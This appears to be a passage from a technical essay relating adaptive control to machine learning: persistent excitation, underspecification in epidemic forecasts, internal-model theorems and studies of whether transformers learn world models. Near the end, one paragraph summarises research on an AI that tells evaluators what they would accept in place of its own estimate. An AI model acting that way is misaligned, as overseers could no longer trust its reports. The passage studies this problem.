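The discrepancy affects the output differently in the two cases. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* that the output error in regression is $d^\top x$, while in adaptive control $d^\top w$ first passes through the loop's dynamics. For example, when the two-gain controller's gains are frozen at $(1,-2)$ instead of $(2,-3)$ and the reference is $\sin 2t$, the matrix from the earlier calculation gives $d^\top T d = 0.25$, the mean square of a sine wave of amplitude 0.71. The loop reduces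 the amplitude at that frequency by a factor of $\sqrt5$, giving the output error amplitude of 0.32 found earlier.

Real data seldom have an exact null space. If $x_2$ equals $x_1$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.01, the data determine both weights in principle. But the weights $(1,1)$ now have an excess loss of only 0.0001 in training, compared with 2 on the new inputs. If the step size is chosen to remove the error in the sum of the weights in one step, gradient descent takes about 28,000 steps to halve the error in their difference. Mallinar's team derived bounds that scale each direction's contribution by the ratio of its variance in the new data to its variance in training. They also found on real images that blurring could reduce a linear model's error while added noise increased it. This fits the scaling, since noise adds variance in directions where photographs have little.

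An engineer can sometimes work out which directions in parameter space the data leave undetermined. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers signals such as $w = (\sin t, -\sin t)$, which excite only one of two directions. Its algorithm finds the excited directions as it runs, and without noise the parameter error in those directions goes to zero exponentially. The paper also lets several estimators, whose data excite different directions, exchange their estimates. If no direction is in the null space of every estimator's data, the group can recover all the parameters, although no single estimator could.

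### An epidemic that fits two forecasts

D'Amour and colleagues begin their examples of underspecification with a model of an epidemic, which has something of both cases. It is a dynamical system with physical parameters, like a plant, but gradient descent fits it to a fixed record of past data, as in machine learning. If $s$ is the share of the population still susceptible and $i$ the share infected, then

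$$\dot s = -\beta\, i\, s, \qquad \dot i = \beta\, i\, s - \frac{i}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person is infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so $s \approx 1$ and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts determine this difference and very little else.

Later in the epidemic, the two parameters matter separately. Infections peak when $s$ has fallen to $1/R_0$, where $R_0 = \beta D$ is the number of people one case infects at the start. Dividing one equation by the other shows that $i + s - (\ln s)/R_0$ stays constant, at about 1, so the share infected at the peak is $1 - (1+\ln R_0)/R_0$.

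| | $\beta = 0.3$, $D = 10$ | $\beta = 0.7$, $D = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $R_0$ | 3 | 1.4 |
| Share infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |
| Share ever infected | 94% | 51% |
| Early growth rate if $\beta$ is halved | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The last row matters most to a health ministry. If people halve their contacts, the epidemic keeps growing in one model and dies out in the other. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) reaches the same conclusion from a statistical analysis. It recommends the growth rate for a first look at an outbreak and warns that the effect of interventions is hard to predict from early data.

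The forecast that gradient descent returns depends on the initial value of $D$. In the early phase, the loss depends on the parameters only through the growth rate, whose slope is 1 with respect to $\beta$ and $1/D^2$ with respect to $D$. At $D = 10$, gradient descent therefore changes $\beta$ a hundred times as fast as $D$, so $D$ barely changes. Suppose the true growth rate is 0.2 and two runs start at $\beta = 0.5$. The run starting at $D = 10$ ends at about $(\beta, D) = (0.30, 10)$, with a predicted peak of 30 per cent, and the run starting at $D = 2$ ends at about $(0.69, 2.05)$, with a predicted peak of 4.7 per cent. D'Amour's team likewise obtained a wide range of forecasts by changing only the initial value of $D$.

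The null space here is only approximate, because the susceptible share falls slightly from the first day. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) explain in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* that perfect data would determine both parameters even before the peak, but noisy data often can't. They simulated an epidemic with $\beta = 0.21$ and $1/D = 0.07$ in a population of 10 million, added noise, and fitted the model 1,000 times. The estimates lay close to a line along which $\beta - 1/D$ is constant. Although the data ran until more than half the population had been infected, the estimates of $R_0$ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, which by the formula above corresponds to peaks of 13 to 48 per cent.

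Their approximation also shows that data from later in the epidemic would distinguish the candidates. Raising both rates in that simulation by 0.035 changes the predicted course by about 70 people on day 40 and 18,000 on day 80. The later data come too late for an early forecast, but epidemiologists don't have to wait for them if they can get other kinds of information. D'Amour's team note that studies of the virus in patients help to determine $D$, and data on social contacts help to determine $\beta$.

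### Excitation inside a network

Gaudio's team compare the methods of the two fields one by one. The basic update law of adaptive control is a continuous-time form of gradient descent. Control engineers sometimes add a term that pulls the parameters towards zero, which is the same as the squared penalty on weights in machine learning. Control engineers also use dead zones for much the same purpose as early stopping. Gaudio's team also liken persistent excitation to perfect test error. The comparison holds if the test can use any inputs, because $d = 0$ makes $d^\top T d$ zero for every $T$, but an ordinary held-out test measures only $d^\top S d$.

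A pull towards zero makes the answer unique, but the real measurements still don't fully determine it. In the two-weight example, a run that starts at $(3,0)$ ends at $(2.5,-0.5)$ without the pull. With a slight pull, every run ends close to $(1,1)$. Nar and Sastry note that a squared penalty is equivalent to adding one invented measurement for each weight, with a small input along that weight's axis and the answer 0. The enlarged dataset has no null space, so it meets the formal requirement for excitation, but only the engineer's invented measurements constrain the weights in the direction $(1,-1)$.

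Nar and Sastry's main argument concerns networks with several layers. Each layer's weights multiply the signals from the layer before, so those signals have to vary enough to excite the weights. Nar and Sastry prove that if a deep linear network, which has no nonlinear step between layers, has a single output and a penalty on its weights, and gradient descent converges from a random start, then every weight matrix almost surely has rank 1. The signals leaving each layer then vary only along a single line, and adding more training examples doesn't change this.

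This result is about weights, and the network's outputs may still be determined. A linear network computes $v^\top x$ for some vector $v$, however many layers it has. If the training inputs vary in every direction, they determine the best $v$ even though the hidden layers lack excitation. Nar and Sastry also describe a hypothetical case in which the outputs are affected. Suppose the first two coordinates of every training input are zero and some hidden unit computes their product. The unit outputs zero throughout training, so the training data don't determine what the later layers do with its signal. Changing the inputs slightly hardly helps, since changes of 0.02 in each coordinate give a product of only 0.0004. An input whose first two coordinates are 1 would give a signal of 1, which could have any effect on the output.

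They therefore propose disturbing the signals in every layer during training. In a test with a four-layer network that classified pictures of horses and planes, disturbing only the inputs made the network more robust on its training images but not on new ones. When they disturbed all the layers, robustness on the training images became a good predictor of robustness on new images. The task was small, and the improvement doesn't prove that weak excitation caused the original lack of robustness.

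### Which solution does learning reach?

When many parameter values fit, the learning procedure picks one. Boffi and Slotine (2019), in *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinear Adaptive Control and Prediction*, prove which one for a family of adaptive controllers. In the notation used here, their update law is

$$\dot\theta = -\big[\nabla^2\psi(\theta)\big]^{-1} w\,e,$$

where the engineer chooses the strictly convex function $\psi$. It defines a kind of distance from $\theta$ to any other point $\vartheta$, called a Bregman divergence:

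$$B(\vartheta\,\|\,\theta) = \psi(\vartheta) - \psi(\theta) - \nabla\psi(\theta)^\top(\vartheta-\theta).$$

With $\psi = \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$, the law is the ordinary one and $B$ is half the squared distance. Boffi and Slotine show that if the parameters converge to a value that matches the plant along the whole trajectory, that value has the smallest divergence from the starting point among all matching values. The ordinary law, started at zero, therefore finds the matching parameters with the smallest norm.

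Differentiating the divergence $B$ gives $\dot B = e\,w^\top(\vartheta - \theta)$. At any moment, $w^\top\vartheta$ is the same for every $\vartheta$ that matches the plant, so the divergences to all these candidates change at the same rate and their order never changes. The controller's final parameters have zero divergence at the end, which is the smallest of any candidate, so they must also have had the smallest divergence at the start.

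The choice of $\psi$ can matter as much as the starting point. In the two-weight example, if $w_1$ learns nine times as fast as $w_2$, a run from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1.8, 0.2)$ instead of $(1,1)$. An engineer might choose these learning rates only for speed, but they also change the prediction for the input $(1,0)$ from 1 to 1.8. The earlier version with squared weights, which preserved their ratio, corresponds to $\psi = \sum_j \theta_j\ln\theta_j$.

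Boffi and Slotine acknowledge that the theorem's condition on the whole trajectory is strong. In Boyd and Sastry's simulation with a constant reference, the gains started at $(0,0)$ and had to add up to 0.5. The nearest such pair is $(0.25, 0.25)$, but the controller ended at $(0.85, -0.35)$. The signals varied in both directions during the start-up transient, so the gains that later gave zero error did not match the plant then. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and a rule of thumb based on it would have predicted final gains far from the actual ones.

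Researchers in machine learning study the same preference for small norms in models with more weights than training examples. In linear regression without noise, gradient descent from zero recovers the part of $\theta^*$ that the training inputs excite and leaves the rest at zero. How much the missing part matters depends on the data. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) derives an error bound for minimum-norm solutions, and this bound can go to zero even when the input distribution shifts.

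A preference for small norms also doesn't guarantee that two networks will agree. D'Amour's team analyse a network with one hidden layer of random, fixed weights. Training adjusts only the output weights, and finds the ones with the smallest norm that fit the training data perfectly. When the network and the dataset are very large, two networks with different random hidden layers have indistinguishable held-out error. But for either network, there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the other's. Both solutions have minimum norm, but each norm is defined in terms of that network's own random features.

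### Different weights, same function

Even a perfect, unlimited dataset can't determine the weights of a typical network. For example, if a hidden unit computes $a\max(0, bx)$ with $b>0$, doubling $b$ and halving $a$ leaves the output unchanged for every $x$, so $(a,b) = (2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(4,0.5)$ all give the same function. Reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change the output either, and ten units have more than 3.6 million orderings.

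The null-space formula still works for small changes to the weights if we replace $x$ by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. At $(2,1)$, the rescaling direction $(2,-1)$ lies in the null space of $S$ and also in the null space of $T$ for any new inputs, so an error in this direction never affects a prediction. Counting the unidentified directions in a network therefore overstates the problem, because many of them do not change what the network computes.

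Two networks that give identical outputs may differ after the same additional training. When training resumes, the hidden unit's slope $ab$ initially changes at a rate proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which is 5 for $(a,b)=(2,1)$ but 16.25 for $(a,b)=(4,0.5)$.

### Is there a true parameter?

Boffi and Slotine assume, as control theorists commonly do, that some fixed parameter vector describes the plant exactly. An epidemic has a real average infectious period, at least approximately, but it's hard to say what the true weights of a photograph classifier would be.

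*Improving Neural Network Robustness via Persistency of Excitation* (Sridhar, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a network has true parameters. It states a theorem that gradient descent converges to them if the step size is small enough and each step makes an acute angle with the direction from the current parameters to the true ones. The two-weight example is a counterexample. If the true parameters are $(2,0)$, small steps from $(0,0)$ satisfy both conditions but lead to $(1,1)$. The proof finds a matrix with full excitation for each step separately, but it doesn't establish one lower bound on the excitation for all steps, as "persistent" requires. In experiments, the paper's step-size rule improved robustness to deliberately altered images by up to 15 percentage points, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

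Networks can have true weights in a restricted setting. In *Sufficient Conditions for Persistency of Excitation with Step and ReLU Activation Functions*, Lekang and Lamperski (2022) consider a plant whose unknown part is a weighted sum of known hidden units, so the controller only has to learn the output weights. They prove that the units' signals are persistently exciting if, in every window of time, the plant's state crosses each unit's switching boundary, crosses only one boundary at a time, and moves enough between crossings. In their simulation, the learned weights converged to the true ones. If the controller also had to learn the hidden units, the weights would not be unique because of the rescalings described above.

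The lack of a true parameter doesn't completely separate the two fields, because control engineers also face plants that no setting of their model describes exactly. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) explains that when a network only approximates the unknown dynamics, its weights may drift indefinitely while the tracking error stays bounded. Åström's self-tuning regulator did well with an estimate that was wrong because its model left out a term.

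We can avoid the problem by comparing functions instead of weights. If $f$ is the trained network and $f^*$ is the function the engineer wants, the mean squared difference between them can be zero on the training distribution and large on another. This comparison doesn't require linearity or true weights, but the engineer must specify the right output on unfamiliar inputs, which is sometimes a matter of choice. For example, D'Amour's team note that a question-answering system needs knowledge of the world, which might be undesirable in a translation system.

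### Learning in use and data that depend on the learner

If the reference signal of the two-gain controller changes from a constant to $\sin 2t$, the error returns and adaptation moves the gains towards their correct values. A frozen network with weights $(1,1)$ would predict 1 every time it received the input $(1,0)$. However, the controller's first error is no smaller than the network's, and continued adaptation has its own risks, including the slow drift and bursts that España and Praly analysed.

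The difference in how the data arise is more fundamental. An adaptive controller influences the data it receives, whereas a model trained on a fixed dataset can't change its inputs, whatever its weights. Boffi and Slotine compare adaptive control to reinforcement learning for this reason, since a reinforcement learner also learns from the results of its own actions. When the learner influences its data, the matrix $S$ depends on the parameters. For example, a regulator that always applies the same feedback gain keeps its input and output on a single line, which can hide the existence of a better gain.

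Nar and Sastry use a standard example from reinforcement learning, the choice between two slot machines. Suppose one machine pays out with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.7. A player tries each once, then always chooses the one with the higher average so far. If the worse machine pays out on its first trial and the better one doesn't, the player never returns to the better one. This happens with probability $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. Gaudio's team note that reinforcement learning often includes deliberate exploration to prevent this, while a controller is usually meant to follow its target closely, which reduces the variety of its data.

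Adaptation in some recent controllers is more like training on a dataset. In *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025), the controller stores past inputs and outputs and keeps using them to update a deep network, so the signals need to be informative only long enough to make a useful recording. Conversely, excitation can decay in ordinary training even though the dataset never changes. Nar and Sastry show that with the cross-entropy loss, the usual one for classifiers, the influence of examples that a linear classifier already gets right fades exponentially.

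### Theorems and experiments

For Boyd and Sastry's controllers, an engineer can count the frequencies in the reference signal and calculate the dimension of the set the parameters will approach. Nobody can do the equivalent for a large network by inspecting its training data, so the image and language experiments had to rely on retraining. Most of the theorems about networks in this section concern linear models, linear networks or networks with a fixed hidden layer.

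The control theorems have restrictive conditions too, such as a known plant order and no noise. They also don't provide a way to calculate how much freedom remains in a particular network.

### Weights, function or behaviour?

Data might thus determine any of three things: the system's weights, its function from all possible inputs to outputs, or its behaviour on the inputs it will receive.

| Case | Weights | Function | Behaviour in use |
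|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit $a\max(0,bx)$, varied data | no | yes | yes |
| Two weights, $x_1 = x_2$ in use as in training | no | no | yes |
| Two weights, $x_1 \neq x_2$ in use | no | no | no |
| Early epidemic, forecast for the next few days | no | no | nearly |
| Early epidemic, forecast of the peak | no | no | no |

For someone who only wants a system to work, behaviour in use is the level that matters. In the linear case, this behaviour is determined if every direction in the null space of $S$ is also in the null space of $T$. This condition is much weaker than persistent excitation, and it explains why so many controllers and networks with unidentified parameters work well. However, the engineer may not know $T$. When the system's own actions affect its inputs, $T$ also depends on which candidate solution the engineer has deployed.

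The less an engineer knows about future inputs, the more of the function the data must determine. The individual parameters matter when someone wants to use them for another purpose, such as designing a new controller, retraining the network or predicting the effect of an intervention. For example, $\beta - 1/D$ is enough to forecast next week's case numbers, but deciding whether to restrict contacts requires knowing $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

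## What does success show about a system's model of the world?

An adaptive controller can drive its error to zero even when its parameters are wrong, so success doesn't show that a system has an accurate model of its environment. Such a model would be useful when future inputs are unknown, because it could guide the system in new situations. Two classical theorems seem to imply that success requires an accurate model. One is Francis and Wonham's internal model principle, which concerns controllers that drive an error to zero. The other is from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Both are consistent with the adaptive controller's wrong parameters, because the "models" in these theorems contain much less than the word suggests.

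### What the classical theorems prove

In its linear form, the internal model principle concerns a stable loop. Suppose first that the controller receives only the error:

$$\dot\eta = \Phi\eta + Ge, \qquad u = \Gamma\eta.$$

Suppose also that it completely removes the effect of a sine-wave disturbance of frequency $\omega$. Once $e = 0$, the controller has no input but must still supply the sine wave that cancels the disturbance. The equation $\dot\eta = \Phi\eta$ must therefore generate that sine wave by itself, so $\Phi$ must have eigenvalues $\pm j\omega$.

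This conclusion need not hold if the controller measures the disturbance directly and the engineer knows the plant exactly. Suppose the plant is $\dot y = -y + bu + d$ with a constant disturbance $d$. If $b = 1$, the law $u = -d$ brings the output to zero without an integrator. But if $b$ is 1.1, the output settles at $-0.1d$. An integrator, $\dot\eta = y$ with $u = -\eta$, brings the output to zero for every positive $b$. This is why the principle includes the condition that the error must still go to zero when the plant's properties change. The principle requires a model of the disturbance, and the integrator contains no information about $b$.

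Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a regulator that observes the state $S$ of a system and chooses an action $R$. Together, $S$ and $R$ determine an outcome $Z$, and a good regulator makes $Z$ as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. A regulator that chooses at random between actions leading to different outcomes from the same state could lower the entropy by always choosing a suitable one. So some optimal regulator follows a fixed rule, $R = h(S)$, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

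Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the rule can be trivial. If $Z = R \times S$, for example, the action $R = 0$ gives the outcome 0 in every state, so a regulator that ignores the system is optimal. Even a rule that depends on $S$ need not contain any information about what the system will do next.

### How wrong parameters can satisfy the principle

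In the two-gain example, the gains $(1,-2)$ gave zero error under the constant reference $r = 1$, although the correct gains were $(2,-3)$. If the engineer freezes the gains at $(1,-2)$ and the plant changes from $\dot y = y + u$ to $\dot y = 1.1y + u$, the output settles at 1.11 instead of 1. The frozen controller therefore does not meet the principle's condition about a changing plant.

If adaptation continues, the error returns to zero. But when $r = 1$, the update law for the first gain is $\dot p = -e$, which is an integrator. The adaptive controller's update law therefore contains a model of constant signals, whatever the values of the gains.

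Controllers with adaptive oscillators also satisfy the internal model principle, because they can generate the sine wave they cancel even when a quadratic factor of their internal model is undetermined. Regulation requires a controller to reproduce only the signals it encounters, so it doesn't determine any surplus structure in the model or the response to signals that haven't occurred. The principle's conclusion covers a whole family of signals because its premise is that regulation succeeds for all of them, which a single successful run can't establish.

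Exact regulation may also be rare in practice. Bin, Bernard and Marconi (2020), in *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models*, mention a conjecture that, for nonlinear systems, the slightest change in the plant or exosystem makes exact regulation fail. In their own design, the prediction error of the fitted internal model bounds the regulator's final error, which goes to zero if the candidate models include a correct one.

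### Agents that adapt to many changes

More recent theorems concern agents, which choose actions to achieve goals, and use "model" in a stronger sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses of "world model" ranging from models of dynamics to video generators, and notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns a causal model, which is a graph showing which variables influence which, together with the associated probabilities. It can be used to predict the effects of intervening to change a variable.

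They consider an agent that makes a single decision after learning how its environment has changed. The change may be any "local" intervention, which fixes or transforms a variable without reference to the others, or any random mixture of such interventions. If the agent responds optimally to all of them, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences its utility, the measure of its success. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average.

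The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the utility function, that the best policy depends on the environment, and that the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables that determine its utility. The last assumption fits a classifier but not a robot that moves objects. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like the robot.

A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. An agent guesses whether a variable $Y$ is 0 or 1 and scores a point if it is right. The observer tells it that someone will either set $Y$ to 0, with probability $q$, or set another variable, $X$, to 1 and leave $Y$ alone. If setting $X$ to 1 gives $Y = 1$ with probability 0.8, then a guess of 1 is right with probability $0.8(1-q)$. This falls to 0.5 at $q = 0.375$, where the best guess changes from 1 to 0. The observer can find this switching point by varying $q$, and then calculate $0.5/(1-0.375)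 = 0.8$. If the switch comes at $q = 0.167$ when $X$ is set to 0 instead, the probability that $Y = 1$ is 0.6 in that case. Because the two probabilities differ, the observer can conclude that $X$ influences $Y$.

An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. The errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its regret, the shortfall from the best possible utility, when the regret is small. Weak causal links may then be missing from the recovered graph.

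The result also limits what training can achieve. Any joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ could come from an environment in which $X$ influences $Y$ or from one in which $Y$ influences $X$. Data from an undisturbed environment can't distinguish the two, so no amount of it can guarantee an agent that responds well to every intervention. The designer also needs data from changed environments or further assumptions about the causes.

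### Agents that achieve many goals

An agent may instead stay in one environment and pursue many goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. They assume that the agent achieves every such goal with a probability at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

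Under these assumptions, an observer can work out an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The observer estimates the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both require the agent to keep returning to $s$ and taking $a$ for a fixed number of trials. The agent achieves the first goal if $s'$ results at most $r$ times, and the second if $s'$ results more than $r$ times. An optimal agent pursues the likelier goal, so as $r$ rises, it switches from the second goal to the first when $r$ reaches the median number of times $s'$ results. If the agent switches at $r = 3$ with ten trials, the probability must be between about 0.26 and 0.36. If it switches at $r = 30$ with 100 trials, the probability must be between about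 0.296 and 0.306.

The general bound also allows for imperfect agents:

| True probability | Goal depth $n$ | Allowed shortfall $\delta$ | Largest error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

An agent that maintains even a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals must have accurate probabilities. In the last row, though, the error can be almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this definition and still estimate the probability of a rare event poorly, which may matter a great deal if the event is an accident.

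The result does not hold for agents with short horizons. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals one step ahead, its choices place no bound on any transition probability. If one action reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, the agent takes the first. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1.

They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantees for these agents. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory to agents that see only part of their environment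 and to less general agents.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The premise is also demanding. The goals in the proof amount to bets on each transition probability, so near-optimal choices reveal those probabilities. An engineer who has seen an agent succeed at several hundred ordinary tasks doesn't know whether it would choose well between such bets.

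### Does a variety of goals act as excitation?

If a system makes near-optimal choices across goals that test every transition, the transition probabilities in its model must be nearly correct. This closely parallels adaptive control, where zero error under persistently exciting signals implies that the parameters are correct.

Suppose a robot can leave a room by two doors. Door A opens on 90 per cent of attempts and door B on 50 per cent. If the robot's only goal is to leave, it uses door A, and would do so even if door B opened on only 10 per cent. Its success therefore shows almost nothing about door B. Having the robot choose between "door B opens on at least 40 per cent of attempts" and "door B opens on fewer than 40 per cent" would test that probability. More trials would determine it more precisely, much as stronger excitation makes a parameter error easier to detect.

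However, persistent excitation guarantees that a suitable controller will learn the correct parameters, whereas the theorem about general agents assumes that the agent is already competent. Training on varied goals may fail to produce such an agent.

Some facts also remain open no matter how varied the goals are. Richens and colleagues consider an environment whose state has two variables, $X$ and $Y$, with $X$ influencing $Y$ within the same time step. The transition probabilities don't determine the direction of this influence, so an agent can be optimal for every goal without that information. It would need the information if someone intervened on $X$, so changing the environment can reveal things that changing the goal can't.

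### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Evaluators usually observe an agent in a few settings and want to predict what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI maximises a known measure of success according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the observed setting. They then work out which decisions the AI might make in a new setting under any causal model that fits the observations.

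In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments. A variable $Z$ records whether a patient's blood pressure is at one level or another. Their equations give these frequencies:

| | $Z=1$, success | $Z=1$, failure | $Z=0$, success | $Z=0$, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Treatment 1 succeeds in 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 in 40 per cent, so the AI chooses treatment 1. If every patient takes a second drug that fixes $Z$ at 1, which treatment will the AI choose?

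For the 40 per cent of patients who would have had $Z = 1$ anyway, the drug changes nothing. Nobody has observed the other 60 per cent with $Z = 1$, so a model can assign them any success rate and still fit the data. Treatment 1 could therefore succeed in 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 in 20 to 80 per cent. The advantage of treatment 1 lies between −40 and +80 percentage points, so the evaluators can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the table exactly. In one, treatment 1 succeeds in 80 per cent of patients after the change and treatment 0 in 20 per cent. In the other, the rates are 40 and 80 per cent.

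Greater overlap between the settings can make a prediction possible. Suppose 80 per cent of patients naturally had $Z = 1$, and that among them treatment 1 always succeeded and treatment 0 succeeded half the time. After the change, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 80 per cent of all patients and treatment 0 in at most 60 per cent. Treatment 1 would therefore be the better choice under every model that fits the data.

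Observations from more settings can narrow the range, while errors in the AI's model widen it. In the original example, if the AI's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the range grows to between about −55 and +88 points. If the AI learns only that something about $Z$ has changed, not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. All these bounds depend on knowing what the AI maximises.

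Evaluators might instead ask the system what its model implies, but its behaviour during training leaves a similar ambiguity about its answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI that reports its own best estimate with one that predicts which answer its human evaluators would accept. The two can give the same answers as long as the evaluators judge correctly, but they may differ on questions about facts the evaluators can't observe. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy that depends only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest AI, even when all the feedback during training is correct.

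### A street map learned from taxi routes

These theorems assume much more competence than ordinary success at a task requires. Researchers can study what ordinary success shows about a system's model of the world by training a network in an environment whose structure they know.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a sequence of compass directions. The networks learned to predict the next direction without seeing the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths computed with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

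A common test of such a network is whether its predicted next move is legal, but passing can be very weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A player who ignored the board and chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They therefore added two tests, compression and distinction. Compression tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Distinction tests whether, when two routes lead to different situations, the network identifies continuations that are legal after one but not the other. They also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones to see whether it could recover from detours.

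| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

A perfect map would score 1 on both new tests. The first network almost always found a valid route, usually the shortest, but replacing one turn in a hundred made nearly a third of its routes invalid.

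Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the routes that the random-walk network produced. The map contained streets with physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the real map of Manhattan, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors couldn't explain the result.

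Random walks combine streets in many more ways than shortest paths do, so their advantage resembles the effect of excitation. But the random-walk network also had about three times as many training routes as the second network and thirty times as many as the first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Networks trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern, with one that learned from synthetic games doing well on both new tests and one that learned from championship games doing poorly.

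In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute the conclusion about the random-walk network. They found an accurate map in its internal signals. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from these signals whether the taxi was there with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they altered the encoded position, the network usually changed its next turn to suit the new position.

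Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to the network losing track of its position on unfamiliar kinds of route. Origins and destinations in the map reconstruction test were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. They also question what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network had located both routes at the correct intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the test.

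Their results support the original criticism of the other two networks, in which the same method could reliably identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. All three networks almost always predicted legal turns, so that success did not show whether a network had an accurate map. Failures didn't show this either, because the random-walk network had a good map but sometimes used it badly.

The training objective also affects which model a network learns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same random walks but also trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state. The map reconstructed from its routes was visibly closer to the real one.

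### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

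They then fine-tuned the network on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state (the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities). If the network had an inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics, it should have generalised similarly for orbits in similar states, but often it did not.

The network also did badly when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. They searched for formulas that matched its predictions on five samples of solar systems and found a different law each time, never Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is a mass, and three of the five laws didn't include distance. For a comparison model with access to the true state, the search found Newton's law in every sample.

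Part of this test depends on a planet's mass, which its orbit hardly determines. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass cancels out of its acceleration. When a planet is tiny compared with its sun, its mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network that learns only from orbits has little information about it. This may explain some of the errors in the size of the force, but not why distance is missing from the fitted laws.

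The method also measures what the network learns during fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may not use everything the network already contains. Vafa and colleagues chose this method because people often adapt such networks to new tasks. In their Othello experiments, networks with a stronger bias towards the true board state also learned new tasks about the board better. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got the board wrong but the legal next moves right. They suggest that the networks group positions with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the random-walk taxi network, which also had an accurate map, so grouping alone doesn't show that a network lacks a more detailed model.

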